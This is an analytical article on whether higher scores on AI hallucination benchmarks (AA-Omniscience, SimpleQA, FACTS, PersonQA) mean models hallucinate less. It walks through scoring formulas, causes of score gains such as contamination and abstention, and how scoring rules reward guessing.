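# Do Better Hallucination Benchmark Scores Mean That AI Models Hallucinate Less?

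## What hallucination benchmarks measure, and how a score can improve

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently whether or not what they write is true. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. A hallucination benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure how often this happens. Developers publish scores with each new model, independent testers publish their own, and many of the scores improve from release to release. The models may not have become more dependable for users to the same degree, because scores can improve for several different reasons.

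Some researchers define hallucination more narrowly. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses the word only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in the prompt. It treats agreement with the world as a separate property, factuality. Its example is a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it matches the training data. The distinction helps developers decide what to fix. Outsiders can seldom apply it because they do not know what the training data contained, and most of the scores that developers quote count all wrong answers the same way, whatever caused them.

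### Two settings, and how a test runs

Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can recall without search or supplied documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of four tests from Google, one of which measures parametric knowledge with 2,104 short questions. One question is "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song", and the answer is Tommy Morgan.

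In grounded answering, the model works from a supplied or retrieved source, and a hallucination is a claim that the source does not support. One item in Google's grounding test consists of a document on how US courts have read a budget provision about medical marijuana, an instruction to use only that document, and the question "What did the first circuit conclude?" A response can be true and still fail if the document does not support it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the test is graded in two steps. Judge models first disqualify responses that do not meet the request, which keeps safe but empty answers from scoring well. They then count a response as accurate only if the document supports all of it.

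A model that does well in one setting may not do well in the other. Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on parametric knowledge and 36.2% on grounding, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of parametric knowledge of the same name, which the company Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The model receives a question and no tools. Its prompt says to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering incorrectly. A second model, the grader, compares the response with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "25" as partially correct,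 because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it is not certain without a reference table, the grader marks the question as not attempted, which is an abstention.

The boundaries between grades depend on the grader's instructions. Jackson and colleagues require version numbers to match exactly, so "1.5" in place of "1.5.0" is wrong, not partially correct. If a model says it doesn't know and then suggests two names, one of them right, they count the response as an abstention. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, is stricter about hedging. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) grade a response as wrong if it names the right footballer but adds that the model thinks another man also scored, though it isn't sure. A model that often hedges could therefore score differently on the two tests just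 because their grading rules differ. A grader can still apply its own rules quite reliably. When Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers by hand, they disagreed with two of the grades.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model answers c correctly, p partially and i wrongly, and abstains on a. Jackson and colleagues define three measures from these counts:

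- Accuracy: A = c / N
- Hallucination rate: H = i / (N − c), which is the same as i / (p + i + a)
- Net score: (c − i) / N

Artificial Analysis multiplies the net score by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A model that scores zero gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Artificial Analysis called this scaled score the Omniscience Index before version 1.1 of the test.

A simple identity links the three. By the definition of H, the number of wrong answers i equals H(N − c). Dividing by N gives the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, i / N = H(1 − A). The net score is accuracy minus that share, so

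net score = A − H(1 − A).

Any two of the measures therefore determine the third. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these figures imply that it answers about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

H's denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so H is not the share of answers that are wrong, though it is easy to misread that way. When a model learns more facts, the denominator shrinks, and H can rise even as errors fall. This happened with two Anthropic models from 2024. The first three rows below are their SimpleQA results from Wei and colleagues, and the remaining rows are calculated from them.

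| | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions (A) | 23.5% | 28.9% |
| Abstained, of all questions | 39.6% | 35.0% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 36.9% | 36.1% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly (H) | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 61.2% | 55.5% |
| Net score | −13.4 | −7.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones, but its hallucination rate, H, still rose. The identity implies that the share of wrong answers falls whenever 1 − A shrinks by a larger proportion than H grows. Here 1 − A shrank by 7.1% and H grew by 5.3%. Bang and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", but they divide wrong answers by the questions attempted. By that definition the rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, so hallucination rates are close to useless for comparing models unless their denominators are given.

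### Five causes of a better score

The most welcome reason for a better score is that the new model knows more. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models with public weights were clearly more accurate than smaller ones, though their hallucination rates were not consistently lower. Whether greater knowledge helps outside the benchmark depends on which facts the model has learned. For instance, every question in Google's parametric test can be answered from Wikipedia, and a model that recalls Wikipedia better may be no more accurate about the details of a pension scheme.

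A model can also get better at abstaining without gaining any knowledge. On the same Google test, Cheng and colleagues report that o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 1.9%, while the later GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and abstained on 13.3%. The remainder, which is wrong answers plus a few that the grader could not classify, fell from about 41% to 31%, while accuracy fell by only about one point. That looks like a good result for users, provided the model also abstains more outside the test, which it may not. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an explicit statement that a wrong answer is worse than none. Few people add that to their questions, so a model may abstain on the benchmark because it is told to and still guess in ordinary use.

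Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the public web, where people post benchmarks. Bang and colleagues blame contamination for the saturation of TruthfulQA, an older test whose scores no longer distinguished between models. To guard against it, testers keep some questions private. Jackson and colleagues, for example, released only 10% of theirs. A model that has memorised a leaked answer does know that fact in a limited sense, but its score on leaked questions is not evidence of how well it knows other facts.

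Test-task training is training on material that resembles a benchmark's form or subject without containing its questions. For example, a developer might generate a hundred thousand short questions about obscure facts and train a model to answer or decline them. The model could learn something useful in any setting, such as how to better distinguish facts it recalls reliably from those it doesn't, or something of very little use, such as giving the day, month and year because graders reject the year alone. Keeping the benchmark's questions private doesn't prevent this, because practice on similar questions raises scores on hidden ones too. Writing new questions for each test doesn't prevent it either. Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia for each run of their short-answer test, so the questions can't leak in advance, but their code is public and a developer could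 use it to generate the same kind of questions for training.

Finally, a score can improve without any change to the model if the grader, prompt, tools or question set changes.

AA-Omniscience has been through several such changes in about a year. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview. By August 2026 it was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and that month Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with GPT-5.6 Luna and also changed the graders of two other tests. Scores on the company's overall index, which combines many tests, rose slightly. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis then cut the question set from 6,000 to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models' net scores fell as a result, and the company warns against comparing them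 directly with scores from the earlier version.

For the second version of its grounding test, Google likewise kept the prompts but changed the judges. Tools can also affect scores. Cheng and colleagues mention that Gemini models of the time answered 30% of one batch of questions without search and 38% with it. A reader of a results table can easily miss whether search was on.

### What counts as a real gain

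When scores rise from one release to the next, the scores alone cannot show which of these five causes raised them. Each release yields four shares (correct, partial, wrong, abstained) that add up to 100%, so at most three are independent, and five causes can change them. Some causes also have the same effect. For example, learning a fact from an encyclopedia and memorising an answer from a leaked test file both turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Comparing more releases does not help much, because the causes tend to grow together. A later model usually comes with more training, newer methods and more recent data, and public test questions have had more time to end up in that data.

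An improvement in a benchmark score is a real gain if it also appears on new questions and tasks that nobody could have trained for and that resemble what people bring to the model. Checking this means comparing the same two models, old and new, on those questions and tasks. The gain can be real even if the developer trained the model to do well on the benchmark, provided that the training also made it more truthful in ordinary use.

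Suppose a tester wants to separate the possible causes of a score gain, and gives an old and a new model three sets of questions, with the same grader and prompt throughout.

| Invented figures | Errors, old model | Errors, new model | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| New questions of the same form | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Users' questions | 40% | 36% | 4 |

Of the 15-point improvement on the public test, 5 points disappear on new questions of the same form, so they are specific to the test's items. Another 6 points remain on those new questions but disappear on users' questions, so they are specific to the form. The remaining 4 points are general, so the real gain is a little over a quarter of the published improvement.

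The subtraction shows where the gain occurred but doesn't fully explain it. Contamination is the obvious explanation for the 5 points, but the 6 points could come from test-task training or from real new knowledge of obscure facts that users rarely ask about. Real data would also be harder to interpret, because three sets of questions will rarely start from the same error rate, and a fall from 40% to 30% is not obviously equivalent to a fall from 20% to 10%.

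Chance could also account for the 5-point item-specific part. If each set had 1,000 questions and the sampling errors in the error rates were independent, the 95% margin on that part would be nearly 6 points either way, too wide to rule out zero. Giving both models the same questions narrows the margin, because their errors overlap, but small differences between falls in error rate are still hard to establish.

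### Benchmaxxing

Critics of a new model often accuse its developer of benchmaxxing, an informal term for optimising a model for benchmark scores beyond what improves it in use. The accusation covers very different practices. A developer may knowingly train on leaked answers, or may merely fail to filter them out of a web crawl. It may commission thousands of training questions that resemble the benchmark's. It may tune how readily the model abstains to suit one scoring rule, or report the best result from several prompts and settings. It may also give the model legitimate practice on the skill that the test measures, such as declining to answer when recall is weak. An outsider cannot tell from the score alone which of these practices a developer used.

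Bang and colleagues link narrow optimisation for a benchmark to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people target it. Yet testers also want developers to respond to their tests. Wei and colleagues hope SimpleQA will encourage developers to train more trustworthy models. Jackson and colleagues penalise wrong answers because, they argue, tests without a penalty reward guessing. A developer that responds by training its models to abstain is therefore doing what the testers asked for.

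Whether the charge is fair then depends mostly on how much of the gain was limited to the benchmark. In the invented example, that means comparing the 5 points that appeared only on the benchmark's own items and the 6 that appeared only in its question format with the 4 that reached users. Intent matters for blame but hardly affects how to interpret the score, since an answer key that got into a web crawl by accident inflates accuracy as much as one that a developer put there on purpose.

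## What the published scores show across successive releases

Published hallucination scores for the best models have improved quickly since late 2025. AA-Omniscience gives the clearest record, because one company asks every model the same questions and reports knowledge and guessing separately. On its original question set, the best net score rose from 4.8 to 44 in ten months. But the models that raised the best score improved in different ways, and some gave more wrong answers than an earlier, lower-scoring model from the same developer.

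### The AA-Omniscience record

Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions from authoritative sources, then revise or discard any that were ambiguous or depended on one source's wording. For example, one question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. It had too many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

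Of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

The table gives the leader on each measure at five dates.

| | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.8, Claude 4.1 Opus | 39%, Grok 4 and GPT-5 | 26%, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
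| March 2026 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56%, Gemini 3 Pro | 25%, Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| April 2026 | 33, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57%, GPT-5.5 | 17%, Grok 4.20 |
| September 2026 | 44, GPT-6 Astra | 67%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 1%, MiniCPM5-1B |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | 54, Gemini 4 Carbon | 68%, Claude Fable 5.1 | 4%, Gemini 4 Argon |

All three measures improved a great deal, but at none of these dates did one model lead on two of them.

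The last row comes from the rebuilt question set, so the step from 44 to 54 is not a ten-point gain. Jackson and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43 on the old questions, and Artificial Analysis gives it 46 on the new ones, although most models' scores fell with the change. The change therefore affected models differently, so no single correction would put the two versions on one scale.

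The best score is also a poor guide to the typical model. By March 2026, Jackson and colleagues had published results for more than 200 combinations of model and setting, and fewer than 20 of them had more correct answers than wrong ones.

Newer training data can't explain much of the rise in accuracy, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information that first became public in 2025. How the questions were chosen may explain some of it. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. That probably lowered the scores of the models used for filtering more than those of later models, which have different knowledge gaps. A later model could then score higher without knowing more overall. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is unlikely to account for a rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 67%.

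Scores have also changed without a new release. Gemini 3 Pro's net score was 13 in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and 16 by March 2026. GPT-5's accuracy at its high reasoning setting rose from 39% to 41% over roughly the same period. Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and report a standard deviation below 0.005. If that is on a scale from −1 to 1, it equals less than half a point, so a three-point change is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of two or three points between successive releases is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is better.

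### More knowledge or fewer guesses

The formula from the previous section (net score = A − H(1 − A)) shows how each release improved. At launch, GPT-5 (high) had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly (0.81 × 61%) and had a net score of about −10.

In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model answered 37% of questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 43% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 86%.

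GPT-5.5's share of correct answers was 18 points higher and its share of wrong answers 12 points lower, yet its hallucination rate was higher. The whole improvement came from greater knowledge, because the model had become slightly less likely to hold back when it lacked the right answer. Abstentions and partial answers together fell from about 12% of questions to 6%.

The same calculation works for other model families. The rows below use the March 2026 results, except for GPT-5.5, whose result is from April. The last two columns are calculated.

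| | Accuracy | H | Wrong, of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | 53% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41% | 82% | 49% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38% | 51% | 32% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44% | 80% | 45% | −1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | 52% | 87% | 42% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
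| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 28% | 39% | 28% | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (reasoning) | 22% | 29% | 22% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (reasoning) | 32% | 47% | 32% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40% | 46% | 28% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 74% | 54% | −28 |
| Kimi K2.5 (reasoning) | 34% | 65% | 42% | −8 |

Google's Gemini models improved for different reasons in two successive releases. From 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 17 points and the hallucination rate went up slightly, so the gain came from knowledge. From 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy fell by less than a point, while wrong answers dropped from 40% of questions to 22%. Nearly all of those 18 points became abstentions or partial answers, which raised the best net score from 16 to 33 without any gain in knowledge.

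OpenAI's releases did not improve steadily. GPT-5.1 cut wrong answers from 49% to 32%, mainly by guessing less. GPT-5.2 answered more questions correctly but also guessed far more often, and its net score fell back below zero. Later models raised the net score again through higher accuracy. GPT-5.5 had a higher net score than GPT-5.1, but it gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

Across Anthropic's Sonnet models, the net score did not track the rate of wrong answers. Three successive releases scored very close to zero, while their wrong answers went from 28% of questions to 22% and then to 32%. Sonnet 4.6 raised the score to 12 but gave more wrong answers than Claude 4 Sonnet, which had a net score of zero. Its score was higher because its correct answers had increased much more than its wrong ones.

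From K2 to K2.5, Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, rose in accuracy, its hallucination rate fell, and its wrong answers dropped by 12 points. Its net score rose by about 20 points, compared with 17 for Google's step from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, but the net scores alone don't show that Kimi's improvement was broader.

Some of these comparisons change both the model and its reasoning setting. Many models have adjustable reasoning effort, and testers often report scores at the highest setting available. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 gave 38% correct and 38% wrong answers. At its highest setting, it gave 44% correct and 45% wrong, and its hallucination rate rose from 61% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate instead fell with more reasoning, from 76% with none to 61% at the maximum. The setting doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1, since GPT-5.2 gave more wrong answers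 even at medium effort than GPT-5.1 did at high effort.

The improvement looks even less regular over a longer period. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o answered 20% of the questions correctly and 30% wrongly, for a net score of −11. GPT-5, released nine months later, doubled the accuracy but gave so many more wrong answers that its net score was only three points better. When the test launched, Jackson and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, beat newer and larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less. Most of the progress in net scores that people now cite happened after the test came out. This is consistent with developers responding to a useful measure, as its designers hoped, but also with developers training models towards the test.

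### Cautious models and knowledgeable ones

Some releases cut the hallucination rate sharply. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had a rate of 64%, and by April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 had a rate of 17%. The newer model seems to answer fewer questions correctly, however. Its net score was not among the top three that month, and the third-best score was 20. With a hallucination rate of 17%, a net score of 20 or less means an accuracy of at most about 32%, compared with 41% for Grok 4. Wrong answers still fell much further, from 38% of questions to at most 17%.

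Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4% on version 1.1. It was not in the top three on that version, so by the same reasoning it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. When it did not answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

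Someone who can check answers quickly, or who is looking for leads, may prefer Fable for its extra 20 points of accuracy. But Argon is much safer for someone who will act on answers without checking them, because it answers at most 4% of questions incorrectly, compared with 22% for Fable.

A low hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to usefulness. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Other models of about its size had answered well under 10% of the questions correctly in March. If MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was similar, it achieved its low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

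Press coverage tends to treat these measures as one. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score of 54. But Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, nearly three times Argon's. Carbon led on net score because it combined a fairly low hallucination rate with much higher accuracy.

A high rank on Artificial Analysis' overall index is even weaker evidence about hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate. A model like Claude Fable 5.1 would gain only about three and a half index points if it stopped hallucinating on the test altogether. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an index score of 65 for that model, which was released in November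 2026. This is the highest score of the 74 models compared, but it doesn't show whether the model hallucinates less than its predecessor.

### OpenAI's PersonQA and SimpleQA figures

OpenAI's results go back further, and some of them got worse in 2025. The company publishes them in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany its models. One test, PersonQA, was a set of questions about people, based on public facts. According to the February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5, that model had an accuracy of 78% and a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA, compared with 28% and 52% for GPT-4o.

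Two months later, the card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini compared them with the older o1.

| | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucination rate | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100%, and o4-mini's add up to 99%, so OpenAI's hallucination rate appears to be the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Under AA-Omniscience's definition, the hallucination rate on PersonQA was about 30% for o1 and about 80% for o3.

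OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. It attributed o4-mini's result partly to its size, since smaller models know less. The explanation for o3 fits its PersonQA results, where correct answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17, which would have lowered its net score from 31 to 26. On accuracy alone, o3 would have looked like an improvement. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern on AA-Omniscience. It gave more correct answers than its predecessor, but its wrong answers increased by more, so its net score was lower.

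PersonQA figures from different system cards don't form a reliable series. In the GPT-4.5 card, o1 had 55% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate, but in the next card it had 47% and 16%. Some of the differences between models that people read as progress are no larger than these changes. Comparisons are safer within one card, where OpenAI tested the models side by side.

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 still reported SimpleQA, on which the new reasoning model did slightly better than o3, but dropped PersonQA. It put more weight on long answers and on prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic. That change was reasonable because users seldom ask for a single fact about a person. But OpenAI's recent models had got worse on PersonQA, and without new scores outsiders could no longer see whether later models did better.

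### Which results developers publish

Developers decide which results to put in a launch announcement. A company that runs ten hallucination tests and publishes only the three scores that improved can give a false picture of progress even if every published number is accurate. Selection can also happen without intent to mislead, for instance when a team drops an old test because it no longer separates good models from bad ones.

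Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, found that developers seldom publish results on tests of responsible AI, a category in which it includes factuality. For some other parts of that category, such as fairness and privacy, it says the standardised data needed to track progress do not exist. Factuality is better covered because outside companies test it. The survey draws on AA-Omniscience and on Vectara's leaderboard, which measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document.

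Independent testing deals with much of this problem. Artificial Analysis publishes a model's score whether or not the developer likes it, which is how GPT-5.2's decline became visible. But the developer still chooses what to train for, and it knows which tests outsiders will run.

The research institute Epoch AI ran its own evaluations on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that its results mostly matched the scores developers had reported. This is good evidence that developers don't routinely invent scores or rely on undisclosed set-ups that others can't reproduce.

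It is no evidence about training towards the test. Suppose that a reported score is the sum of three parts:

reported score = s + t + e

Here s is the score the model would get on new questions of the same kind, t is the extra it gains from training towards this particular test, and e is any error or exaggeration in the report. When Epoch runs the same questions on the same model, it measures s + t, apart from some random variation. Subtracting Epoch's result from the developer's leaves e, because both include s and t. A model with a t of 20 points would therefore pass the check as easily as a model with none.

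Epoch's finding may also not fully apply to hallucination scores. A multiple-choice answer is easy to mark, but a hallucination score depends on the grader, how hedged answers are counted and which denominator is used, so two honest testers could get different results. OpenAI has not released the PersonQA questions, so outsiders can't rerun that test.

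## What each scoring rule rewards: guessing and abstaining

Gemini 3.1 Pro doubled its predecessor's net score without answering more questions correctly. GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 because it guessed more often, even though it answered more questions correctly. How readily a model guesses depends partly on what its developer trains it to do well at. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep hallucinating partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Three of its four authors work at OpenAI and the other at Georgia Tech.

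### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Their account begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Suppose the model also has to sort statements into true and false, where half are true and half are falsehoods picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that, leaving out some small terms,

error rate when generating statements ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting them.

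The result applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in their training text, and it holds even if that text contains no errors. A model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

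Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, so hallucination is not inevitable. But a developer who judges models by accuracy has a reason not to teach this, because a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" never earns one. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most.

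OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article published with the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA. The last three rows below are calculated from its figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct, of questions attempted | 24% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate (H) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |

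The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing. In a later, peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that the GPT-5 model becomes the more accurate of the two once the prompt states how answers are scored. Its lower accuracy in the table therefore came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

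"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) proposes stating the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a correct one scores 1 and an abstention scores 0, then a model with probability p of being right gains on average by answering when p > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams, such as India's JEE, also have announced penalties for wrong answers.

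Kalai and colleagues want this change made to mainstream tests, including coding tests. They doubt that a few specialised hallucination benchmarks can do much while all the others still reward guessing.

### The confidence at which answering pays

The same reasoning applies to scoring rules that testers already use. Suppose a model can answer one more question, with probability p of being right, or abstain. Ignoring partial answers, the thresholds for p are as follows.

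| Scoring rule | Answering raises the expected score when |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | p > 0 |
| Net score | p > 50% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | p > F/2 |
| AA-Omniscience's part of the Artificial Analysis index | p > about 1/(3 − 2A − H) |

If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, giving it adds p to the expected number of correct answers, while abstaining adds nothing. Guessing therefore raises expected accuracy whenever p is above zero. Net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so an answer adds p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only when p is above 50%.

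According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model taking the test should aim to give many correct answers and few incorrect ones. The F-score combines these aims by taking the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts m of N questions and gets c right, then F = 2c/(N + m). If it attempts one more question, with probability p of being right, its expected score becomes 2(c + p)/(N + m + 1). This is higher than F exactly when p is greater than F/2.

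Suppose a model attempts 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. Its F-score is 0.556, and the model can expect to raise it by answering any other question if it is more than about 28% confident. If it attempts another 100 questions and gets 30 right, its F-score rises to 0.558, but its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) falls from 20 to 16. A developer could report those extra guesses as an improvement or a decline, depending on which rule it chose. The confidence threshold is half the F-score, so it is never above 50% and is lowest for the weakest models.

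The fourth rule is less familiar. In version 5.0.1 of its overall index, Artificial Analysis gives a model 10A + 5(1 − H) points for AA-Omniscience, where A is accuracy. A correct answer in place of an abstention raises A by 1/N. It also takes one question out of the denominator of H, which raises H by about H/(N(1 − A)). A wrong answer leaves A alone and raises H by about 1/(N(1 − A)). Answering therefore pays when

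10p > 5[pH + (1 − p)]/(1 − A),

which rearranges to p(3 − 2A − H) > 1.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, which has an accuracy of about 59% and a hallucination rate of 11%, the threshold is about 58%. This is consistent with a direct calculation on 3,000 questions. If Carbon answered 100 more questions, its index would rise by about 0.07 points if it got 70 right and fall by about 0.07 points if it got 50 right.

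For Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 69%, the formula gives a threshold of 105%, which no model can reach. By these figures, Fable would lose index points by replacing an abstention with a correct answer, because the rise in H would lower the index slightly more than the rise in accuracy would raise it. The published figures are rounded, so the true threshold could be just under 100%, but either way an extra correct answer would barely change the index.

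The weights also produce an odd result at the low end of the scale. A program that declines every question has a hallucination rate of zero and gets 5 of the 15 points. GPT-5, which had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate at the test's launch, would get slightly less than 5 points under these weights.

### Higher scores without new knowledge

If each rule has its own threshold, a developer can raise a score by changing when the model stops answering, without teaching it any new facts. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. In a separate run without this check, they added a sentence to each question explaining the scoring, with the same points and penalties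 as the net score.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check | Net score with rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 | 14 |

GPT-5's net score rose by 23 points with the check, although the model was the same. That is more than the 17-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

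Simply stating the rule also helped, and Grok 4 gained 20 points from one added sentence. Two testers could therefore publish very different net scores for the same model if only one mentions the penalty in the prompt.

### When learned abstention is a real gain

One could argue that raising a score by abstaining more is legitimate. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and most users would probably agree. Someone who asks how many people a lift can carry is better off with no figure than with a wrong one. On this view, a test that penalises wrong answers is closer to what users need than a test of accuracy, and developers are right to train for it.

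That reply is convincing about the direction of the incentive, but it doesn't settle how much users gain. How much harm an error does depends on the question, and Kalai and colleagues accept that a 50% threshold won't suit every use, though they think it is arguably better than a threshold of zero. More importantly, the reply depends on the model declining the right questions, both on the test and outside it.

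#### Declining the right questions

Abstention helps most if the model's confidence tracks its correctness, but the published measures are poor at showing whether it does. In the invented example below, a model answers all 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. It then learns to decline 300 of them, either at random or by choosing those it is likely to get wrong.

| Invented figures | Correct | Wrong | Net score | H | Correct, of questions attempted |
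|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 400 | 600 | −20 | 100% | 40% |
| Declines 300 at random | 280 | 420 | −14 | 58% | 40% |
| Declines 300 doubtful ones | 370 | 330 | 4 | 52% | 53% |

Random refusals improve the net score because most of the model's answers were wrong. They also cut the hallucination rate by almost as much as well-chosen refusals do. Only the last column, the share of attempted questions the model gets right, separates the two, so it is the better measure of whether a model has learned to identify questions it would get wrong.

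By that standard, the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did fairly well. With the check, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%, so only about a fifth of the answers it withheld were right. Disagreement between two attempts was evidently a useful sign of error. The questions included no instruction to abstain, so the same check could plausibly help in ordinary use.

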